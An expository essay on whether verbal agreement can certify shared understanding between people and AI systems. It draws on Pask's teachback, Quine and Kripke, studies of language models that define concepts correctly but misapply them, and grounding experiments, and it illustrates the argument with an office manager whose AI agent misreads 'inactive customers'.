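# Whether agreement in conversation can certify that a human and an AI understand each other

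## What is teachback, and what was it meant to show?

Teachback is a procedure for checking whether a learner has understood a topic. The learner explains the topic in his own way and says how he derived the explanation. Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, made it part of conversation theory, an account of learning that he and his colleagues at System Research Ltd had worked out by the mid-1970s. In everyday use, the word means only saying back what one was told, and people now do this with software. Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to put urgent messages at the top of her inbox. The assistant replies that it will move time-sensitive messages to the top and leave the rest in order of arrival. She confirms this and turns to other work.

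An assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and that writes its replies in the same way. The manager and the assistant agree, because their replies show that both accept the same statement of the task, but they may not have a shared understanding of it. Each has a concept of urgency, which here means a way of sorting messages into urgent and not urgent and acting on them, rather than the words for it. Their understanding is shared if the two concepts give the same results, within a stated tolerance, on the cases that matter for the purpose. The manager might be content, for example, if she and the assistant would differ on no more than two of the next hundred messages. To certify shared understanding is to give enough evidence of it to meet a standard set in advance. In the office example, nobody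 had set a standard, and neither the manager nor the assistant had sorted any messages when they agreed.

### Why words were not enough for Pask

Pask took up the same problem with pupils and tutors. In his 1976 article *Conversational Techniques in the Study and Practice of Education*, he argued that verbal agreement is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a pupil can learn the description of a topic by rote and repeat it on request without being able to use it. A tutor who agrees with that description has learned only that the pupil can repeat it.

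Pask defined a concept by what a person can do with it. He used "topic" to mean a relation between things, and "concept" to mean a procedure that brings the relation about when someone carries it out. *Styles and Strategies of Learning* (Pask, 1976), a companion article, repeats this definition and defines memory as a procedure for reproducing a concept. Suppose one person draws a circle with a pair of compasses, and another writes a short program that plots every point at a given distance from a centre. The procedures share almost no steps, and a transcript of the two people describing them might look like a disagreement, but both produce the same figure. On Pask's account, two different models, such as these procedures, agree if they give the same result when someone executes them. A third person who can recite the textbook definition of a circle, but has no way to produce one, can describe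 a circle but lacks the concept.

The test of agreement is therefore practical, and Pask's group built machines to run it. The largest was CASTE (Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment), and INTUITION was a cheaper version for schools. Pask's book on applications to education, *Conversation Theory* (1976), describes how both worked.

Before any learner arrives, an expert in the subject draws a map of it. Each point on the map is a topic, and the links show which other topics a learner can derive it from. The expert attaches instructions to each topic for building a model that brings the topic about. One module of INTUITION held 30 or 35 topics, with lamps to show the state of each. The learner sees this map throughout and accepts the rules before starting.

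The student then picks a topic to aim for. This step needed a check because some students chose a topic by its position on the display. Pask reports that they typically said "it's at the top" or "it's the next one up", and could not say what the topic was. His group enriched the descriptive material, which increased exploring five- to tenfold, but some students still could not describe their topic. The group then required students to answer multiple-choice questions about the topic's description by stating how confident they were in each alternative. Students could proceed only if their score passed a threshold, conveniently set at 0.8.

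Once the learner has an aim, he may ask for a demonstration, which is a card laid over the modelling equipment with instructions for building a model. He must then build one himself. For the course on probability, the equipment was STATLAB, a bench on which students could set up chance experiments in several stages. A learner who claims to understand conditional probability sets up and runs an experiment that exhibits it. The model passes if it runs and its behaviour satisfies the relation in question. The tutor, whether a person or a machine, must also check that the learner has not copied a demonstration. INTUITION kept an electrical record of every demonstration a student had used, to detect and prohibit copying.

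The last part of the test is the derivation, in which the learner shows how he reached the topic from its neighbours on the map. In CASTE this was a trace of his route, which the display showed as topics changed state one after another. INTUITION also let a student claim a topic he already knew without working up to it, but he then had to build the model, give a path for deriving the topic, and explain the topics from which the path started. Pask wanted the derivation because he thought a learner could recover a faded concept only by rebuilding it from other things he knew, so having the finished model was not enough.

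### Agreement at two levels

When a learner has passed both parts, he and the tutor have what Pask called a two-level agreement, one agreement on the explanation of the topic and one on its derivation. His example is the oscillator. A weight on a spring, pulled down and released, moves up and down until friction stops it. Electric charge in a circuit of a coil and a capacitor surges back and forth in much the same manner until resistance damps it. If $x$ is the displacement of the weight and $q$ the charge on the capacitor, the standard equations are

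$$m\ddot{x} + r\dot{x} + kx = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L\ddot{q} + R\dot{q} + \frac{1}{C}\,q = 0.$$

They have the same form. In Pask's analogy, mass ($m$) corresponds to inductance ($L$), friction ($r$) to resistance ($R$), and the spring's stiffness ($k$) to the inverse of capacitance ($1/C$). He adds that other pairings a student might imagine lead to inconsistency.

Agreement on the explanation of the electrical oscillator means that the learner can build a circuit that oscillates as the topic requires. Agreement on the derivation means that he can derive the electrical oscillator from inductance, capacitance and resistance, or from the mechanical oscillator through the correspondences between the two.

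A learner can fall short on either count while saying nothing false about the equations. For example, a learner might correctly state that the same equation governs both systems but pair the spring's stiffness with capacitance instead of the inverse of capacitance. Ignoring friction, the spring oscillates at a frequency of $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{k/m}$ and the circuit at $\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$. Making the spring four times as stiff doubles its frequency, so this learner expects a capacitor four times as large to double the circuit's frequency. The larger capacitor actually halves it, so the prediction is four times the actual frequency. A tutor who asked only for the principle would have agreed with everything the learner said. The error appears when the learner changes the capacitor and runs the circuit.

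The missing derivation is harder to notice, because both models may work. Pask found it "not uncommon" for students to learn the electrical oscillator and then learn the mechanical one from scratch, even though somebody had told them that the same equations govern both. Nearly all the effort of learning the second one was unnecessary. Pask says they had the common principle "merely verbalised as a formula". Unlike students who learn by rote, they understood what they had been told, but they did not use it to learn the second oscillator.

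Pask sets beside this the student who sees likenesses everywhere. He likens a termite's nest to an ant hill, and the ant hill in turn to a city. If the tutor then wants to know what a city resembles, he offers the ant hill again. He may even be able to explain the ant hill rather well, as a social organisation of insects with chemical signals, and then be unable to say how that organisation applies to a city. In Pask's analysis the demand for an explanation keeps a learner from resting on empty or misunderstood analogies of this sort, while the demand for a derivation works against the waste of sound ones. That is the main argument for having both levels. (Whether the thing agreed on is also true is a separate question, for which Pask had separate criteria.)

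### The spoken version

Pask's teachback is the form of the test that needs no special equipment. A human tutor takes the machine's place and stays neutral, drawing out an explanation and a derivation for each topic without supplying either. The tutor and student speak what Pask calls a slightly stilted form of English, with a map of the subject in front of them. In practice, sessions could last only about an hour and a half. Elsewhere in the book, Pask explains that people cannot keep up the role over a large subject while following their instructions exactly and recording everything that happens.

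Pask acknowledged what was lost in the spoken version. Part of the subject map stays in the tutor's head, where neither the learner nor an outside observer can inspect it. Natural language is hard to interpret and may be ambiguous. The tutor also takes part in the learning he is supposed to observe, and so biases it. When Pask compares the two arrangements, he writes that CASTE "does unequivocally secure understanding", but says only that he believes the condition teachback secures is fundamental, and that this belief "could be faulted".

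Pask traced teachback to the interviews that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky used to explore children's thinking. The experimenter and the child usually had an object between them, such as a puzzle or some jars of water, and both could point at it, change it and see what happened. He thought a shared object was almost essential for adults too, though it didn't have to be physical. Without one, in his view, two people cannot reach some agreements, and others, even when reached, remain "inherently ambiguous to an external observer".

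Pask tested how much difference these demands make by comparing real teachback with a control condition that closely resembles the exchange in the office. In this condition, which he called ineffective teachback, the tutor followed a similar administrative procedure but asked only for correct responses and did not require the learner to show understanding. The 62 students, from two polytechnics, studied the classification of imaginary animals, two topics in biology (the menstrual cycle and the operon, a unit of gene control) and a task in probabilistic inference. Each student had real teachback for one subject and ineffective teachback for another, and the design balanced which subject got which. Pask compared scores on retention tests after teachback with scores before it. Subgroup averages were between 84 and 116 per cent of the earlier score with real teachback, and between 38 and 71 per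 cent with ineffective teachback. Every student did better with the real version.

That effect is large, but the subgroups had only six to nine students each, and Pask's own laboratory ran this test of his theory. The retention tests also leaned towards questions that call for an explanation, which favours people who have just practised explaining. The experiment still gives good reason to think that students who must explain and derive retain more than students who need only answer correctly. But it tested teachback as a way of teaching, and did not measure how often a student who passes teachback has a concept that differs from the tutor's. We would need that figure to use teachback to certify understanding.

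A second comparison, on the probability course in INTUITION, is more relevant to whether correct answers are evidence of understanding. Eleven sixth-form students at one grammar school had to explain each topic by building models. In another condition, ten students used the same map but answered six or eight multiple-choice questions on each topic instead of explaining it. On a written test afterwards, the students who had explained averaged 96.5, and those who had only answered questions averaged 67.7. The explainers were also faster, taking 9.3 minutes a topic against 12.2. The groups are again tiny, and Pask chose the eleven because their school let them finish sessions without interruption, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

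In these studies, some students, whom Pask calls versatile, did about as well when he relaxed the requirements. They seemed to learn by understanding whether or not anyone made them. A student in the multiple-choice condition could therefore pass with either a full or a patchy grasp of a topic, and the tutor could not have told which from the pass alone.

### What the short summaries kept

Most people who know the word "teachback" don't know about the maps and modelling benches. A blog post, *Was Gordon Pask right about conversation* (2013), says that Pask's work reached a wide audience through the educationalist Diana Laurillard, whose model of teaching has teachers judge their actions by learners' feedback. The post also says, rightly, that Pask's theory depends most on the concept of agreement. An undated web summary for students, which shares the title *Conversation Theory* with Pask's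 book, describes teachback as the method "in which one person teaches another what they have learned". That definition doesn't require a working model, a derivation or a tutor who checks for copying, so a pupil who had memorised a description could satisfy it.

Pangaro (2017), in *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour*, is more careful. Paul Pangaro worked with Pask, and he warns that any short paraphrase of the theory is "entirely inadequate". In his own simplified list of the elements of a conversation, he explains agreement as "(sufficiently) shared understanding of concepts, intent, values". He describes the outcome of some conversations with Pask's phrase "an agreement over an understanding".

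The gloss merges agreement and understanding, which the example of the manager's inbox separates. If agreement is the same thing as shared understanding, we can no longer ask whether one is evidence of the other. But Pangaro goes on to explain that the phrase stood for something demanding. Suppose participant A builds up a topic $T$, such as the circle, from topics $P$ and $Q$, such as the compass and the plane, while participant B builds it from $R$ and $S$. To confirm that they mean sufficiently the same thing, each has to work through the other's relations as well as his own. The shared topic, which Pask marks $T^*$, is one that they can reproduce either from $P^*$ and $Q^*$ or from $R^*$ and $S^*$. Pask uses the asterisks because A's own circle is not identical to the shared one, since A has had experiences with circles that B has not.

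The phrase therefore still includes the older demands, because Pask used "understanding" as a technical term for an event in which somebody has explained a topic and derived it, or has built a satisfactory model of it while following a traceable route through the subject. When two parties agree over an understanding in that sense, they agree about something both have already seen performed. A reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense will think that the office manager and her assistant have reached agreement over an understanding.

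### An ordinary chat against Pask's conditions

Pask would not have minded that one of the parties in the office is a machine, because he defines a participant so that the processor carrying its concepts may be a brain, several brains, or a system of people and machines together. In his laboratory, the machine was normally the tutor and the person the learner. Here the roles are reversed, with the manager as tutor and the assistant as learner, but Pask's conditions can be applied to the assistant unchanged.

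The chat has no fixed subject map. Pask's tutor had a set of topics laid out before the conversation began, and both parties could see which ones the learner had covered. A map of "urgent" for this office would include deadlines, who the sender is, the consequences of a late reply, and perhaps messages that look pressing but aren't. The manager and the assistant discussed only the link between urgency and time, and neither had a list to check for what they had left out. A longer conversation would cover more topics, but without a map the manager still could not tell how much remained. If she had given the assistant a written policy on incoming mail, they would have had at least a rough map.

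The assistant's reply describes what it will do. A working model in Pask's sense would be a procedure for ordering messages, and the manager would run it on some real messages and compare the result with her own ordering. Many assistants can write and carry out such a procedure, but the ordinary chat ends before anyone asks for one. The assistant may still sort the mail just as she would, as Pask's versatile students understood without being made to show it, but she said yes before it had sorted any, so her agreement didn't depend on how it would sort them.

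Copying is a particular problem here because the manager's instruction is part of the text the AI works from when it composes its reply, and "time-sensitive" is about the nearest English synonym for "urgent." The closest parallel in Pask's laboratory is a student who rebuilds the model on the demonstration card while the card is still in view. INTUITION logged the cards so that a tutor could discount a model rebuilt this way. A person who hears her own words come back slightly changed could discount the reply too, but people rarely do in conversation.

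The assistant did not explain how it derived its proposed rule from anything else about the office. If the manager asked, she would very likely get a fluent answer, but it would be composed on request, and she could not tell from the chat whether the reasons in it matched whatever produced the original reply. In CASTE, by contrast, the derivation was a record of the learner's route, made while he took it. Spoken teachback shares some of the chat's weakness, because the tutor also depends on the learner's account of himself. But the tutor has the map, and can ask the learner to explain the topics from which the derivation starts. The manager could do something similar by asking which facts about a message make it time-sensitive, and then asking for the same rule starting from those facts.

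The condition of an outside record is partly met, since most chat software keeps a transcript, but a transcript records only words. Pask's equipment recorded the learner's attempts at explanation, which demonstrations he had seen, the order in which he took the topics and how confident he was about them. Pask also separated the participant, who asks the questions, from an external observer, who decides beforehand how the participant should act and then watches. The manager gave the instruction, judged the restatement and was the only person present. A colleague who reads the transcript the next morning can confirm that both parties accepted the same sentence, but he can't tell from it which messages will be at the top of the inbox.

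## Can two parties paraphrase each other correctly and still mean different things?

They can, even over one short instruction. Suppose the office manager next asks an AI agent, a language model with software tools that let it change files and records, to delete inactive customers from the customer database. The agent replies that it will remove customers with no activity for two years, and she says yes. She means customers who have bought nothing for two years, but the agent's procedure deletes the records of customers who last logged in more than two years ago. "No activity for two years" is a fair paraphrase of both readings.

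| Customer | Bought within two years | Logged in within two years | Manager's reading | Agent's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders on the website every month | yes | yes | keep | keep |
| Left for a competitor three years ago | no | no | delete | delete |
| Orders by telephone | yes | no | keep | delete |
| Logs in only to download old invoices | no | yes | delete | keep |

Suppose the database holds 10,000 customers. Of these, 5,500 have both bought and logged in within two years, 4,000 have done neither, 300 have only logged in and 200 have only bought. The two readings give the same result on 9,500 records, or 95 per cent. The manager expects to lose 4,300 records and the agent deletes 4,200, so the total would hardly alarm her. But the 4,200 include 200 people who still buy from the firm. Whether the two parties understand each other depends on how much mismatch is acceptable for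 the task. A match of 95 per cent might be enough for a mailing list, but probably not for permanent deletion.

More conversation of the same kind would not have helped. "Dormant accounts" and "people who no longer use us" also fit both readings. If the manager had asked for reasons, as Pask's tutor asks for a derivation, the agent could have answered that old records clutter the database, and she would have agreed. Only a question that distinguished buying from logging in would have exposed the difference, and nothing in the exchange suggested that anyone needed to ask one.

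### Counting the concepts that fit

A concept of "inactive" sorts each of the four kinds of customer in the table into "keep" or "delete", so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible concepts. The agreed sentence settles the customer who does everything and the customer who does nothing, which leaves $2^2 = 4$. The manager holds one of these and the agent another. A third deletes only customers who have neither bought nor logged in, which is arguably the most literal reading of "no activity". The fourth deletes anyone who has lapsed in either respect, which is a strained reading but fits both settled cases.

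If there are $n$ kinds of case and the parties have agreed on $k$ of them, $2^{n-k}$ yes/no concepts are still consistent with what they agreed. With ten kinds of case there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ concepts, and agreement on four cases leaves $2^6 = 64$. If each party's concept were an independent random draw from those 64, the two would match one time in 64, and on average they would differ on three of the six open cases. Each further case they agree on halves the number of remaining concepts, but a restatement that settles no new case leaves all 64, however often they repeat it.

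Real tasks have more than ten kinds of case. A company might record whether each customer has a recent purchase, a recent login, an unpaid invoice, a newsletter subscription and an open complaint. Those five yes/no facts make 32 kinds of customer and more than four billion possible concepts.

The argument proves that agreement on some cases does not logically guarantee agreement on the rest, but not that disagreement is likely. A random draw treats every concept as equally probable, and most of them are absurd. For example, nobody would use "inactive" for customers who have an unpaid invoice and also take the newsletter. How worrying the count is therefore depends on how many of the remaining concepts a person or an AI might actually have.

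### Quine's translator and Kripke's "quus"

W. V. Quine gave one of the best-known forms of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to a stage in a rabbit's life or to an undetached part of a rabbit. Pointing can't distinguish these, because whenever one is present the others are too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "the same", and he can make any of the candidates fit by translating that phrase differently. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other.

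Quine's claim is stronger than the counting argument. Once the manager and the agent have settled every kind of customer, only one concept is left, whereas Quine's rival translations fit every observation the linguist could make. This difference matters little for certification, because shared understanding here means the same results on the cases that matter, and rival translations that give the same results on all of them would meet that definition. If "customer" referred, for the agent, to stages in a customer's life, the manager would see no difference as long as the agent deleted the right records.

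Saul Kripke's example, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is closer to the office. He supposes that a person has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum this person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The two functions give different answers for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. A sceptic asks what shows that the person meant plus all along. The person might explain that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Paraphrases in general have this weakness. When the agent explained "inactive" as "no activity", "activity" was open to the same two readings.

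Kripke's sceptic then asks whether any fact, even one in the person's own mind, makes it true that he meant plus. The manager doesn't need to answer that before she lets the agent run. Her problem is only that a finite set of agreed cases fits more than one rule.

### What people already share

In practice, nobody uses "plus" to mean quus. The usual reply to these examples is that people have similar bodies and senses, learn words from one another, and correct one another when their usage drifts. The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf also relies on a community. We say that a newcomer means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough. Shared life does not rule out the rival concepts, but it makes nearly all of them so improbable that people can ignore them.

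*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reply, so we can ask whether it extends to an AI. In the paper, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples, and an interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S$ such that any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that matches $f^*$ on all of $S$ must be $f^*$. On this account, exams work for people because $\mathcal{F}_h$ is small and orderly. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

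In the office, $f^*$ is the manager's concept. Suppose that, given their common background, a colleague might have only eight of the 1,024 concepts. Four yes/no cases allow sixteen patterns of answers, so four well-chosen cases can tell the eight concepts apart, and a colleague who agrees with the manager on those four has her concept. If an AI might have any of the 1,024, then 64 concepts would still be possible after it agreed with her on the same four cases.

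The reply therefore works only if there are few likely readings and the agreed cases distinguish between them. For "inactive customers", the agreed cases don't do this even when both parties are human. A colleague who runs the website might well think of logins, as the agent did, and he too would accept "no activity for two years".

### How often two people share a concept

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much people's concepts of ordinary words vary. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could separate real differences between people from careless answers. For each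 question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. A statistical model sorted the participants into groups with similar patterns of answers, adding a group only where the data justified the extra complexity. By this measure, the chance that two random people shared a concept ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

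The participants guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Their guesses rose only on questions where agreement was very high. Even when practically nobody shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes/no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split on whether seals are graceful. The number of distinct concepts was similar to that in the first experiment.

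These percentages don't measure how often everyday communication fails. Two people who disagree on whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still pick out the same birds at the zoo, so for most purposes their concepts give the same results. The feature questions come closer to testing how people sort cases, but Marti and colleagues note that people might understand the feature word itself differently. The guesses about agreement are more useful here. If people expect about two-thirds agreement whether the true figure is almost nothing or about 80 per cent, the manager's feeling that she and the agent meant the same thing is poor evidence that they did.

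### Disagreements that a meeting leaves behind

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in working conversation in *Illusion of Alignment*, where "alignment" means agreement between the speakers. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, the modern version of this programming library, but the lead meant the older version, which uses the language Lua.

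Their method uses a model to read a meeting's transcript and each speaker's public role, then write multiple-choice questions about what the group has settled. The participants answer separately. If their answers differ, they judge whether the question has uncovered a real disagreement that nobody had voiced. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write such questions and tested it on 18 real meetings with 43 participants. It uncovered 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, and the participants accepted as valid 94.5 per cent of the questions that they had answered differently. Two other models wrote questions for the same meetings, and all three together found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. Even the trained model found only about half of these, so all three probably missed others.

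The questions may have partly created some of the disagreements. A participant answering a multiple-choice question has to take a position on something he may not have considered, and he may call it a disagreement once he sees that a colleague chose differently. The study also doesn't count the points on which participants agreed, so it gives no rate of disagreement. It does show that ordinary meetings regularly end with differences that the participants hadn't noticed but recognise when somebody points them out.

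Nobody can list every hidden disagreement in a real meeting, so Liu and colleagues also generated artificial dialogues with planted disagreements. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that matched a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.2 per cent when asked to list the disagreements. It scored 49.5 per cent when it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer, the best result of the nine general models they tried. When they also gave it the speakers' private aims and unstated assumptions, its score rose to 82.0 per cent. Most of the information the model lacked was therefore not in the transcript.

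Only 24.2 per cent of the disagreements in these dialogues were about the definition of a term. The others concerned criteria, scope, presuppositions or procedure. The manager and the agent might agree perfectly on who is inactive and still differ on whether "delete" allows a backup, or whether the job covers the database of the firm's other branch. (The percentages describe what the researchers' software produced, so real meetings may have a different mix.)

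The researchers also tried their questions on teams of AI agents, using a group problem-solving benchmark. Teams that only talked solved 24.6 per cent of the problems. Asking the agents to reconsider whether any disagreement remained raised this to 26.2 per cent, while giving them questions from the trained model raised it to 35.4 per cent. Asking whether everyone agrees seems to be a weak check for AI agents too.

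### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

All the participants in those 18 meetings were people, who at least shared a common background. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether an AI's misreadings are as few and orderly as a person's. They call a case a "potemkin" when a model gets it wrong despite having passed a test that would prove understanding in a person. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, produces words that do not rhyme, and then correctly judges that they do not rhyme.

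Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then judged whether examples were instances of the concepts they had defined, produced examples under set constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not qualify. The researchers report overall failure rates of 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

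The researchers doubled the error rate for judging examples so that random guessing would score 1. The models got 27.5 per cent of those questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this scaling and halves all three rates, which brings the other two down to about 20 per cent. But according to the caption of the paper's results table, only the rate for judging examples was doubled, so the models failed the other two tasks about 40 per cent of the time.

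The post's more serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, even though they call the mixture of right and wrong answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". Students often recite definitions that they cannot apply, as Pask's rote learners did. The objection weakens the claim that these failures are peculiar to machines. But a model's correct definition was still an unreliable guide to how it sorted examples, and this is the result that bears on paraphrase.

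A wrong answer does not always mean that a model lacks the concept, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording, and a model may fail because of the format of the prompt. The distinction affects what we may conclude about models in general, but it matters less to the manager, who has to deal with whatever the agent deletes.

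Mancoridis and colleagues also asked whether the models had consistent but unusual concepts, or no settled concepts at all. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so 1.5 per cent of the time (the paper's scores are double these rates). If an agent always reads "inactive" as "no login", one good question can reveal that, but an agent that contradicts itself may answer the question correctly and still delete the wrong records.

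Asking for a definition and a few correct uses as well brought only modest gains when the researchers simulated it. But they credited a model with a concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would meet that standard only about 35 per cent of the time.

### A similar test on 2026 models

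*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) came nearest to repeating the study on newer models, though it used visual puzzles instead of the original concepts. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in this standard form. In five further tests of each rule, each in a fresh session, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether given pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a starting grid. They passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

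Some of this fall is expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and no group of people took the five tests for comparison. Still, the results were not very stable. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

In some puzzles, a model wrote a program that reproduced all the puzzle's examples, then gave a wrong answer in another test. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer matched the output of the model's own program only 21.1 per cent of the time. A low figure is unsurprising, because a fully correct program never produces a wrong answer. But it does show that in most of these errors the model was not applying a slightly different rule that it had written down.

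The models had most trouble with human mistakes, accepting between 47 and 71 per cent of those on the new puzzles as correct applications of the rule. Beger and colleagues point out that such errors often come from a related but mistaken interpretation. The difference between "no purchase" and "no login" is of this kind. If the manager showed the agent a list that a colleague had sorted by the wrong reading, the agent might well approve it.

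The gap between what a model can state correctly and what it can apply varies greatly from test to test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised the mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about behaviour correctly. On another test the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better at the applied questions than at recognition.

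### How far the reply covers an AI

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer an explanation for such gaps. They argue that people who can explain a thing can usually also predict and diagnose it, so we infer one ability from another and are mostly right. Research on the inner workings of language models instead points to many parallel mechanisms behind each output. These vary in reliability, and the ones that produce a good explanation may not be the ones that handle a case. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning and work from the notes on the table, so that it delivers one verdict although no juror ever grasped the whole case. They grant that the human brain also does many things at once, and claim only that in people the abilities occur together reliably enough for the inference to work. If they are right,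 the manager can infer less about how an agent will sort her records from its paraphrase than she could from the same paraphrase by a colleague.

The evidence is mixed on whether models' readings are otherwise like ours. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated with 21 models two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts. Compared with people, the models named fewer properties that refer to inner states and more that are abstract. Their answers correlated well with each other's but very poorly with people's, and larger models were no closer to people. However, the same models did reasonably well at rating the concepts by category. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models make similar mistakes. Both could say that soup gets warmer when someone turns on the stove, but both did badly when the soup was on the table and the right answer was "colder".

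An AI has no human body, but it learns from text by people who use "plus" for addition, so its training probably makes quus-like readings as unlikely for it as upbringing makes them for us. That training helps it little in choosing between two ordinary readings, since people use "inactive" both for customers who don't buy and for customers who don't log in. A colleague would choose using what they know about the firm, for instance that many of its older customers order by phone. The AI knows such things only if somebody has put them in the conversation or the files it reads.

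Suppose the manager notices the ambiguity and says "no purchase in two years", and the agent restates this correctly. If the agent then judges the records one at a time, the results on potemkins suggest that some of its judgements will depart from the definition. If it writes a database query instead, the computer applies the same condition to every record, so she would only have to check that the condition is right and that the table it searches includes telephone orders.

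## Do people and language models build common ground when they talk?

The manager and the agent settled what "inactive" meant in a single exchange. People who work together have many exchanges, in which they ask questions, correct each other and come to rely on what they settled earlier. This builds common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation take each other to know and accept. If a person and a language model also built common ground, their agreement after a long conversation would be much better evidence of shared understanding than one correct paraphrase. In recent experiments, pairs of people built common ground within a few rounds of a task, but a person paired with a model built little or none.

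### Enough understanding to carry on

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe this process, which they call grounding, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). One person presents something, such as an instruction or a name for a thing, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be an "uh-huh", a reply that fits, or continued attention. If it suggests a problem, they repair it by asking and rephrasing. They carry on once they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

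How well people need to understand each other depends on the purpose of the conversation. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) mention that air traffic control could require perfect accuracy, while polite engagement is enough for a chat in a checkout line. People also try to keep their joint effort as low as they can. It is often easier to say something rough and let the listener ask questions than to compose a message that nobody could misunderstand.

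In 1996, Brennan and Clark described how two people who have to keep referring to something with no obvious name try out descriptions, settle on one and shorten it. The result is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between those two people to see and name the thing in a certain way. One pair studied by Zeng and colleagues used different descriptions of a basket for two rounds, and by the third they were calling it the "scary rodent". A newcomer could not work out what they meant from the usual meanings of the words, and another pair would have to form its own pact.

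The grounding criterion is a weaker standard than certification, because partners in a conversation set it as they go, usually without mentioning it, and judge for themselves whether they have met it. They may also set it higher for some parts of the conversation than for others. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a study in which pairs discussed the layout of a bank by text. The pairs made sure that they both accepted the solutions, but took the arguments for them as accepted unless somebody objected. The manager's "yes" to the agent was enough for her purpose at that moment, which was to hand over a job and get on with her day, but she never considered whether it was enough for deleting 4,200 records.

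### Describing baskets to a model

Zeng and colleagues tested grounding with a matching game. One player, the director, saw pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and described them by text message. The other, the matcher, saw the same 12 baskets plus four more, and had to pick out those 12 and put them in the director's order. The two could chat as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that can process pictures and text, took one or both roles in 57 of the 89 pairs.

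Pairs of people placed 80 per cent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 per cent in the fourth, using fewer words as they went on. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the pair began at 85 per cent and then lost about 15 percentage points a round, a rate that would leave them at about 40 per cent by the fourth. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair had the lowest first-round accuracy of the four pairings and did not improve, although they wrote far more than two people did. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 77 per cent.

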